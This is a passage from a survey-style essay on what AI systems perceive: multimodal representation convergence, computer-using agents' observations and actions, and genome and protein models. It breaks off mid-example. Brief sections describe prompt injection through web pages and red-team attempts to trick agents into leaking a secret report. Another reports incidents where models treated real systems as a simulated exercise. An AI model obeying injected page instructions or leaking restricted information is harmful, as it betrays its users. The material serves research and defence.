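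In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that CLIP contains what they called multimodal neurons. One responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". This neuron is in CLIP's image encoder, so it received the word as a picture of letters. Training on captioned images had led the encoder to associate a thing's appearance with its written name. This association also caused mistakes. For example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on it.

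In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed the semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that a language model converts different kinds of input into a shared form in its middle layers. In a model trained mostly on English, the activity there tends to resemble the activity for English words, even when the input is Chinese text or an image. Wu and colleagues also found that changing this activity with an intervention designed using one kind of input affected the output for another, so the model uses the shared form. In models with an attached encoder, such as Qwen3-VL, the shared form is partly an intended result of training.

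Other evidence seems to show that the modalities stay apart. In CLIP, pictures and captions occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap in 2022. A picture of a dog can be closer to a picture of a cup than to the words "a dog".

CLIP's training permits this. Subtracting 0.5 from all four similarities in the table above doesn't change the penalty, which depends only on the differences between them. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the two networks have different concepts. They could organize concepts in the same way despite the gap. To compare them, we need to look at which items each network places near each other.

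### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made this comparison for models that had been trained separately. They hypothesize that neural networks with different training goals, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and text are the shadows, and larger models trained on more data supposedly recover more of the reality behind them.

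They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of items on both lists:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

Here n is 1,024, k is 10, and Nᵢ is the list of neighbours for item i. Better language models generally agreed more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

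They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world of separate events. There, a model trained to recognise which observations occur close together in time ends up with embeddings whose similarity is, apart from a constant:

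log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose a cup and a kettle each appear in 10% of observations and appear together in 4%. If they appeared independently, they would be together in 1%, so the formula gives log 4, or about 1.4. If every event has its own picture and its own sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so the similarities are the same too.

The proof assumes that pictures and sentences distinguish exactly the same events or, in Ay and Löhr's terms, that both systems start with the same distinctions. It therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most for comparing umwelten, in which one input carries something the other lacks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. They expect the amount of information the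 inputs share to limit how far agreement can rise, and they found that more detailed captions increased agreement.

### What the re-tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some similarity measures give unrelated embeddings a positive score, which grows with the length of the embeddings. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only agreement above what shuffled data would normally produce.

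With this correction, much of the evidence for convergence disappeared. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured by the overall arrangement of the embeddings, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by nearest neighbours. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

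*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the overall and neighbour measures also differed in another way, because only the overall measure depended on distances. The paper introduces an overall measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items by the shortest possible network of links, then counts how many links two models share. Agreement on this measure also generally rose with model size.

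They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original values. With a standard ten times stricter, they fell to less than 6%. Scores have to fall under a stricter standard, so the more important result is that larger models also lost much of their advantage.

Both studies used the same 1,024 pairs as Huh and colleagues. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that such a small collection makes agreement too easy. If it contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model.

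They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million items, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable at every size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test and both re-tests mostly measured agreement about broad categories.

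Koepke and colleagues found the same decline for text paired with video and with sound. They also found that agreement has levelled off as language models have improved on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. A line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average does. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary language prediction, the upward trend partly continued. These tests changed only the language model, so they don't rule out further convergence if vision models also improve.

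Missing detail in the captions could explain the disagreement, so Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement then reached 83 to 92% of the level found between vision models on a measure dominated by broad differences, but only 51 to 58% on one that ranks the similarity of every pair of pictures. The researchers conclude that the models have "overlapping Umwelten", sharing broad categories but arranging the details differently.

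They make a good case for different arrangements, but the contrast between broad and fine is less clear than this suggests. When they ranked pictures only within a single category, agreement was 77 to 85% of the level between vision models. When they compared only category averages, it was about 84% of the weakest vision pair's. The captions may also be a limit, because a vision-language model wrote them and such models often miss visual details. Making a caption longer may therefore not add what the language model lacks.

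Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute the agreement that does exist between systems to similar constraints on their development, including their senses, actions, goals and training data. On this view, differences between systems can be useful adaptations, whereas on the Platonic view they should be errors that shrink as models improve. For example, a network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours pick up different image features, but neither has the better model of the world.

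This fits the finding that models of the same modality agree more. But it is hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which constraints matter and how much, because some overlap in constraints could explain almost any degree of agreement. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations might be universal, and disagree with Huh and colleagues mainly about how common these are and whether scale will produce more of them.

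Comparing embeddings can't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical puzzle called the disjunction problem. If an internal state appears for dogs and for foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't help, because both models could be making the same error.

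### Concepts from odd-one-out judgments

Du and colleagues (2025) compared concepts using models' choices in the odd-one-out test, where whether two objects count as similar depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

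According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million of these judgments about 1,854 objects. The judgments came from people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. For each of these three sources, the researchers placed every object on 66 dimensions chosen to predict the judgments.

The method treats two objects as similar if they score high on the same dimensions. Suppose a cup scores 2 and a teapot 1 on a "drink" dimension, while a dog scores 0 on it and only the dog has a score for "animal". Multiplying two objects' scores on each dimension and adding the products gives the cup and teapot a similarity of 2, and both other pairs 0. The method converts these similarities into probabilities as CLIP does, which gives the dog a probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%, of being the odd one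 out. A program adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the real choices. Nobody names the dimensions in advance, so people have to interpret them afterwards.

Both models' dimensions were easy to interpret. Some described categories, such as animals, and others described appearance, such as fine-grained patterns. They aligned strongly with the human dimensions and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. Since ChatGPT-3.5 accepts only text, a model evidently doesn't need pictures to group objects roughly as people do.

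The study is less useful for showing what pictures add, because the two models came from different companies and differed in much more than their inputs. ChatGPT-3.5 judged descriptions or names, whereas the human participants saw photographs, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Its choices may also partly reflect what it has learned about how people classify things.

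The human dimensions suggest that pictures should matter for properties such as color and shape. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists dimensions such as "red", "white", "circular or round" and "long or thin" alongside "food-related" and "animal-related". Text usually makes it clear that a thing is food but often omits its shape. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal activity of Llama 3, a text-only model, to predict people's choices. The predictions were less accurate than the 68% maximum that agreement between people would allow, and the model diverged from people on visually grounded dimensions.

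### What added modalities change

The clearest effect of a new modality is a wider range of inputs. With a camera, a system can detect whether the cup on the table is red without anyone telling it, and with a microphone it can detect that a speaker sounds annoyed. These distinctions are new to its umwelt even if its concepts of red and annoyance don't change.

There is also reasonable evidence that training on images brings a model's concepts closer to people's on visual features. Xu and colleagues found that text-only models were weak on sensory features, and that models with visual training matched people better on the visual ones. This doesn't guarantee better answers about a particular picture, since a vision-language model may still answer from memory, as with the five-legged puma.

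Evidence that images reorganise a language model's concepts is much weaker. The broad categories are already similar without them. The clearest case of reorganisation is the effect of language on vision models. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and that it lost some of this agreement when developers trained it further to classify images. For the effect of images on language models, they cite OpenAI's report that training on images and text together improved a model's performance on language tasks, but we can't tell from higher scores whether its concepts changed.

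A model's representations can also shift without images or sound. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) told text-only models to "see" or "hear" what a text described, and the models' embeddings became more like those of image or sound encoders. Some of the difference between text and vision models therefore depends on which knowledge the text model is using at the time. But telling a model to "see" a cup can't reveal the cup's colour if the text doesn't mention it.

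A system's modalities affect what it can detect, so choosing them may also mean choosing what matters. In *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, Vallego (2026) argues that developers of world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, build in human priorities when they choose sensors, data and goals. He proposes adding inputs such as animal calls and the chemicals that stressed plants release.

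The argument is right about omissions, because a forest model without a microphone or some substitute can't respond to a decline in birdsong. But sensors only limit which values a system can serve. The same microphone could help a conservationist protect birds or a hunter find them. In Vallego's example, a system replaces an ancient rainforest with fast-growing eucalyptus because its only target is to store carbon. Adding a microphone wouldn't save the forest unless the goal also gave some weight to the birds.

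## What can a computer-using agent perceive and do?

Unlike most of the systems described so far, which receive an input and return an answer, a computer-using agent can also change what it receives next. It consists of a language model, usually one that accepts images, and a program that connects the model to a computer. The program shows the model part of the computer's state and carries out the commands the model writes. The program therefore supplies the agent's senses and its effectors (its means of acting), and engineers can change either without retraining the model.

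### Changing a date

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a hotel booking from 12 to 15 October, and the booking form is already open in a browser. The first step might go like this:

1. *Observation.* The program takes a screenshot and puts it in the model's context window, together with the user's request.
2. *Model output.* The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a command such as `click(640, 412)`, its estimate of where the date field is.
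3. *Execution.* The program finds the command in the model's text and sends a real mouse click to the browser.
4. *New observation.* After a short pause the program takes another screenshot, in which a calendar covers part of the form.

Next, the model clicks 15, receives a screenshot with the new date in the field, and clicks "Save". If all goes well, it checks for a confirmation before it writes the command that ends the run.

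*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, describes the loop formally in nearly the same way as Ay and Löhr, with the computer as the world. The agent's internal state is mostly the text and images in its context window. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues kept only the three most recent observations and actions in that window, so by step ten the agent had lost the first screenshot.

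### The same page in three forms

The program can show the model the page in other ways. A browser builds every page from code in a language called HTML, which for the booking form might include:

```
<label for="arr">Arrival date</label>
<input id="arr" type="text" value="12/10/2026">
<button id="save" disabled>Save</button>
```

Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a labelled outline of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. The same part of the form might look like this:

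```
textbox "Arrival date", value "12/10/2026", focused
button "Save", disabled
```

Real page code is much longer than this. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single field takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

| Form | What the model receives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The visible part of the page, as pixels | Anything further down the page or behind another window, and the addresses behind links |
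| Page code | The text and settings of every element, including hidden ones | The finished picture, such as what a photograph shows or where elements end up on the screen |
| Accessibility tree | The role, label and state of each element | Colours, typefaces, most of the layout, and elements that the site's developers didn't label |

If the calendar marks fully booked days only by printing them in red, a screenshot shows the difference but the tree doesn't. The code might mark it with a name such as "full", or only with a colour setting. None of the three shows whether 12/10/2026 means 12 October or 10 December. The agent can find out by opening the calendar, an action that adds a distinction, as in the cup example.

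The program's designers usually remove more information. Accessibility trees in OSWorld could be millions of tokens long, so Xie and colleagues kept only each element's type, name, text, position and size. They also filtered elements by visibility and availability, so the input could omit a greyed-out "Save" button, leaving the model no sign that the form had one.

### Clicks, keystrokes and commands

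A click at coordinates depends on how well the model has located its target. Among 550 failed attempts that Xie and colleagues examined, more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks, often after the model had written a correct plan. If software has shrunk the screenshot to fit the model's image limit, the coordinates must also be scaled back up. To avoid these problems, many agents name an element instead. Given a command such as `fill('12', '15/10/2026')`, the program finds element 12 and puts the text in it. The agent then doesn't need coordinates, but it can only act on numbered elements.

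Keystrokes go to whichever field is active, so the same command can have different effects. In a screenshot, the only sign of the active field may be a thin blinking cursor, which won't appear if the screenshot is taken while it is off. The accessibility tree normally marks which element is active.

A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one that renames a hundred files. It needs no window, and its result comes back as text. For a function call, a developer defines an operation in advance, such as `change_booking(id, arrival)`, and the model writes the operation's name and the values to use. One such call could replace all the clicks in the hotel example, and the agent would never see the form. Depending on its effectors, an agent acts on a spot on the screen, a numbered element or a booking record.

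Current agents mix these methods. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a benchmark of longer tasks, found that clicks made up 27% of the actions of the models it analysed, shell commands 25%, keyboard shortcuts 14% and waiting another 14%. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and function calls, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its work about evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured data, but less well when a requirement appeared only in the visible windows, which an agent working through the shell can miss.

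### What happens between the frames

A computer-using agent receives the screen as separate frames, as a vision model does with video. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that current agents take one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and receive no sound. That interval is at least fifty times as long as von Uexküll's figure for the shortest human moment, and the model never sees a notice that appears and fades between screenshots. Keeping old screenshots in the context window doesn't help, because none of them shows what happened in between.

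*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a warning about mismatched settings that appears and disappears between two screenshots. Even when a screenshot captures a change, the agent may see it too late. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) distinguishes between the times when the screen changes, an observation becomes available, the agent commits to a decision and the computer receives the action. Suppose the agent gets a screenshot of the booking form and takes three seconds to decide where to click. If a banner loads during that time and pushes everything down, a click meant for "Save" may land on "Cancel booking".

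The frames also don't show how much time passed between them. Two identical screenshots could come from the same second or from different days, and the model can tell only if a clock is visible or the program adds the time as text. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which time passed between messages. The models often failed to account for that time when deciding whether to use a tool. Some relied on results that might be out of date, and others repeated lookups unnecessarily.

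Li and Shi built a program that monitors the screen between steps and passes extra frames to the model when at least 1% of the pixels have changed. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short note on anything new it sees. On 100 browser tasks that involve video, speech or changing content, this raised the success rates of existing models, without retraining, by 9 to 48 percentage points in their main chart (their abstract gives 17 as the smallest gain).

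In one task, a page showed five customer reviews in rotation, and the agent had to count how many contained the word "excellent". A screenshot could show only one review. The agent wrote down what each frame contained and gave the correct answer, two, at the third step.

It didn't matter which extra frames the program chose, and most of the benefit came only after the model had described them in text that stayed in its context window. So the agents struggled partly because they didn't retain what they had seen. With Gemini 3 Flash, the extra frames lowered success. The program's extra work also slows the agent down, which can cancel the gain in games.

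Li and Shi chose tasks that depend on such events, so their gains don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work. In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 6 of 108 tasks have a screen that changes between observation and action. In another 10, the task itself changes partway through, for example when a new email arrives. An agent that sees every frame can still miss such an email if it never goes back to the inbox.

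*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes several attempts to replace the fixed pause after each action. Some systems wait for a change in the page's code, some check the screen again just before acting, and one uses a fast visual model to monitor the screen while the main model is idle.

### Instructions and data in one text

An agent receives the output of its tools in the same stream of tokens as the user's request, as a chatbot does. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives a formal model in which the surrounding program converts each tool call's result to text and adds it to the string that began with the user's instructions.

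The booking page might contain the sentence "All guests must now change their arrival date to 1 May". This could be a real hotel rule, an old notice or a stranger's attempt to control the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Special tokens usually mark which words come from the user and which come from the page, but the model has to learn to treat the user's words as commands and the page's as information, because nothing in its construction makes it do so.

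A rule to ignore all instructions on a page would be too strict, because 22 of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require the agent to follow a tutorial, such as a PDF explaining how to file an expense claim. The agent needs to work out which instructions on the screen the user would want it to follow, and it may not be able to tell from the text alone.

### The same model with a different interface

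The program around a model determines what the model receives, so researchers can measure the effect of a better program. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) did this for programming tasks, using SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported by users of Python software. An agent solves a problem by changing the code so that a set of tests passes.

With a worked example in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the problems in an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% with a new interface. Without the example, it solved 7.3% in the shell. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points compares the new interface with an example to the shell without one. The gain is 7 points if both prompts include the example and 9 if neither does.

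The interface has commands for opening, searching and editing files. It shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. After an edit it displays the changed passage, and it rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. When a command succeeds without printing anything, which in a shell produces only silence, the program tells the model so in words. Yang and colleagues also changed one part at a time:

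| Version of the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Accepts edits with syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole file at once | 12.7% |
| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0% |

One percentage point is only three problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger ones are more convincing. Surprisingly, showing search results one at a time, as many editors do for people, worked worse than having no search commands. The model tended to step through every result until it ran out of budget or room in its context window.

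The new interface hardly enlarged the agent's umwelt in Ay and Löhr's sense. With the shell alone, the model could already print any lines of any file and run a syntax checker, so both agents could make the distinctions these actions allow. The new interface made some of them automatically and others in one step instead of several. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent's performance can depend on how easily it can make a distinction.

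Yang and colleagues concluded that feedback should be informative but concise. Long inputs may be less of a problem for newer models. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared page formats on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, on its high reasoning setting where it has one.

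| Model | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Page code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7 | Accepts no images | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4 | Accepts no images | 27.6 |

For GPT-5.1, the page code averaged 56,653 tokens per step, compared with 6,720 for the tree. The extra material helped the stronger models but hindered the weaker ones, which more often tried to use elements that didn't exist.

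The code in this experiment included layout settings such as the stacking order of elements, which a model can use to work out that a banner is covering a button. Clicks landed on an overlapping element less often when models had page code, which suggests that they used the stacking order, though Enomoto and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Formatting explains a little of the result, since GPT-5.1's gain fell from 17.5 points to 13.3 when they wrote the tree with the same kind of tags as the code.

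The code helped mainly with filtering and sorting lists and with reading charts. On the 50 form-filling tasks, GPT-5.1 solved about six fewer with the code than with the tree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about four more. The shorter tree may therefore be just as good for a task like changing a date.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can call it directly. Interfaces like SWE-agent's would then be a temporary stage. Direct calls would eliminate inaccurate clicks, but the agent would receive only what the function's author chose to return. If a warning that bookings after 14 October are non-refundable appears on the hotel's web page but not in the function's output, the agent can't pass it on.

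### From short tasks to long ones

For general work on a desktop, the best form of observation has changed as models have improved. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested four forms on OSWorld. The fourth, called Set-of-Marks, is a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements, so that the model can name a number instead of a position. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered boxes |
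|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tree), GPT-4V (others) | 12.2 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

People who hadn't used the software before solved 72.4% of the tasks. The two GPT models did better with the tree than with a screenshot, probably in part because the tree listed each element's exact position. On 28 tasks that one agent usually handled relatively well, moving or shrinking the windows or covering the screen with other programs cut its success by about 60 to 80%. These changes altered much of the agent's input, though an observer would say the task was the same.

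Despite these results, Xie and colleagues expected screenshots to be the better input in the long run because they work with any software. The field has largely moved to screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses them alone in its main tests because accessibility trees vary between systems and can be incomplete or missing. Leading agents have reached 79 to 83% on the original OSWorld, according to *OSWorld 2.0*.

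The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records, emails and an earlier report. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, from which the benchmark computes a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the two totals for N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

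full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that scored 1, 0.9 and 0.5 on three tasks would have a partial score of 80 but a full-completion score of 33. All the models received screenshots and had up to 500 steps, with a three-second pause after each action. The first three models could take several actions per step.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
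| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

These results are from June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Some later results, including those in *RSIAgent*, cover only an 82-task subset, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

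The agents did worst when they had to find information that wasn't in front of them, keep track of many items, or notice that the situation had changed. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate a program. In the expense task, the claimant's employee details appear only in the earlier report. The agent can open that report, so the details are in its umwelt by Ay and Löhr's definition, but an agent that never opens it doesn't distinguish those details from other possible ones. The agents also devoted less than 7% of their activity to detecting and repairing their own mistakes.

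### An umwelt for each agent

Some engineers have deliberately limited what agents perceive. Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025), in *Situating AI Agents in their World*, took the idea directly from von Uexküll and designed a system that gives each group of AI agents its own version of a shared document. They call each version an aspect and compare it to an umwelt.

The system uses two kinds of intermediary agent to limit what each group can perceive and change. A perception agent reads the full document and rewrites it for one group according to a written policy. The agents working for that group receive only the rewritten version. When they request a change, an action agent summarises it and passes it back. The perception agent then decides whether the policy allows the change. After an update, every group gets a new version.

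For their test, Bentley and colleagues wrote a secret report on an imaginary pandemic with a mortality rate of 100%. Heads of state received everything, while the general public got only reassuring advice. They tried to trick the public's agent into revealing the mortality rate by ordering it to tell medical staff, by claiming the figure was no longer secret, and by inventing a new policy. They ran each test 30 times with GPT-4o and did the same with a system built in AutoGen, a common framework in which the agents shared one group conversation.

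| Trick | Secret kept, separate aspects | Secret kept, AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| Order to disclose | 100% | 63% |
| False claim of declassification | 100% | 37% |
| Invented policy | 100% | 17% |

In a second test, medical staff reported that the incubation period was up to ten days, not seven. The separate versions updated correctly in every run. The AutoGen agents sometimes left their documents out of date, and in one case the public's agent published the figure. Both systems refused the same request when it came from the public.

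The public's agent had never received the mortality rate and so could not reveal it, which makes the perfect score in the first test less impressive. This is also the design's strength, since no question can extract information that isn't in the agent's input. The perception agent is the weak point, because it reads the whole report and only its prompt specifies what to leave out. A request from the public that contained hidden instructions would reach it through the action agent, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection remains a risk. They also note that developers could build the same separation in AutoGen, so the comparison is more between two designs than between two products.

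Here another model selects and rewrites what the agent receives, whereas an animal's own senses do the selecting. According to the public version, the authorities are working to make vaccines available to everybody, but according to the secret report, the disease resists every vaccine. An agent that receives only the public version can't detect the discrepancy.

### Simulated and live surroundings

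The same limit applies when a developer tests an agent. Suppose the developer makes a copy of the hotel's website that returns the same pages as the real one, including the confirmation after the agent clicks "Save". By Ay and Löhr's narrower definition, the copy and the live site are then a single state for the agent, although on the live site a guest may lose a room.

The developer can add a sentence to the prompt saying that the site is a copy. This gives the agent a new reading, but it depends on what the developer believes, like the note about the cup's colour, and can be wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. The models at first assumed that the real systems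 they reached were part of the exercise. The three models involved later encountered signs that the targets were real, and responded to them differently.

Perfect copies of a website are rare. A test site may lack yesterday's bookings, for example, or fail to send a confirmation email. If the agent can discover such a difference, it could in principle tell the copy from the original, but it still has to look for the difference and give it more weight than the prompt. The agent cannot detect a difference that lies only in what happens to other people afterwards.

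### Is the loop a functional circle?

When a computer-using agent changes a date in a web form, its perception and action form a closed loop in the functional sense. The original date, 12 October, is the perceptual cue that prompts the agent to act. The agent replaces it with a new date, which is the effector cue. The next observation contains the new date, so the agent has no further reason to change it. The user's request plays the role that hunger plays in an animal, since without it the date would be one detail among many. A closed loop is only one of the proposed conditions for an umwelt, and it does not satisfy those concerning self-maintenance or experience.

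Unlike the tick, the agent can take several actions without waiting for a new cue between them. In its best run on *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps, or nearly five for each round of observation. It completed slightly more tasks this way than when it took one action at a time (20.6% against 18.5%). The model can evidently predict the results of many simple actions well enough that it doesn't need to check each one.

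Old cues also last longer for an agent. Unlike the eaten berry, the screenshot with the old date stays in the context window until the surrounding program removes it. The model then has two dates in its input and must work out which is current. This may be one reason Yang and colleagues got better results when they reduced all but the last five observations to a single line each. But Enomoto and colleagues found that most models did better with some history than with none. GPT-5.1 gained as much from a record of what changed at each step as from complete copies of the earlier pages, which took almost three times as many tokens.

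## What do models trained on genomes, proteins and cells perceive?

Computer-using agents receive screens designed for human eyes, but foundation models for biology, which developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks, receive information that human senses can't detect. For example, nobody can see or feel the order of the letters in a genome, so biologists and models both get it only through sequencing machines and databases.

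DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Genes are the stretches that cells use to build proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. About 2% of human DNA codes for protein, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, and some of the rest controls which genes are active in which cells.

### Letters, tracks and ranked genes

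Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, receives DNA one letter at a time. According to *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*, software replaces each letter with its UTF-8 number, so A becomes 65 and C becomes 67. An older model, Nucleotide Transformer, receives six letters per token, so inserting one letter moves every later token boundary. In Evo 2, the same insertion adds one token and leaves the others unchanged.

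Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained the full version, which has 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The DNA came from bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms), plants, animals, fungi and viruses that infect bacteria. The context window grew during training from 1,024 letters to 8,192 and finally to a million. In *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026), scoring million-letter sequences took 16 large graphics processors, even with a smaller version that has 7 billion weights.

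The protein model ESM3 takes sequence, structure and function as three parallel inputs, or tracks (EvolutionaryScale, *ESM3*). The sequence track has one token per amino acid. For structure, Meshchaninov's *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* describes a codebook like those used for images, with 4,096 entries for the local shape around an amino acid, so slightly different shapes can share a token. In training, the model fills in tokens hidden from any of the tracks, so it learns to infer structure from sequence and sequence from structure.

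heise online's *AI* gives the training data as 2.8 billion sequences, 236 million structures and 539 million descriptions of function. The largest version has 98 billion weights. EvolutionaryScale used one of the ESM3 models to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to the closest known one. Its claim that this equals "simulating over 500 million years of evolution" is an estimate of how long natural fluorescent proteins would take to diverge that far. The model did not simulate any generations.

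Geneformer receives a cell as a list of its genes, ranked by relative activity. A gene is active when the cell makes RNA copies of it, which a sequencing machine can count. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) divide each count by the gene's typical count in cells where it is active. If a cell has 100 copies of a gene that usually has 100, and 6 copies of a gene that usually has 2, the ratios are 1 and 3, so the second gene ranks higher. This keeps genes that are highly active in every cell from dominating the top of the list.

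A cell with 200 and 12 copies would produce the same list. Ignoring the total is useful if a machine has counted twice as much RNA, but it also removes any real difference in the total amount of RNA.

Chen and colleagues trained the latest Geneformer models on about 104 million human cells, leaving out cancer cells because mutations may change what their genes do. The input holds up to 4,096 genes, enough for every detected gene in 93% of the cells. The model learns by predicting genes that have been hidden from the input. Earlier reports had questioned whether such models do better than always guessing the gene that most often occupies the hidden position. Chen and colleagues found that theirs clearly does, though they ran the test themselves.

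The inputs of these models hardly overlap. A single-letter mutation appears directly in Evo 2's input, but it affects Geneformer's input only if it changes the order of genes in the list. A liver cell and a nerve cell from the same person produce very different lists for Geneformer but have essentially the same DNA, so Evo 2 can't distinguish them. Geneformer's input also depends on the laboratory method. Its embeddings differed between whole cells and isolated nuclei, because nuclei yield fewer detectable genes. Further training on cell types largely removed this difference.

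### From a probability to a score for harm

Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter, as a language model predicts the next token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each letter in turn. To score a mutation, researchers compare the logarithms for two versions of the sequence:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(reference sequence)

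For example, a gene usually begins with the letters ATG. Suppose a mutation changes the T to a C, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

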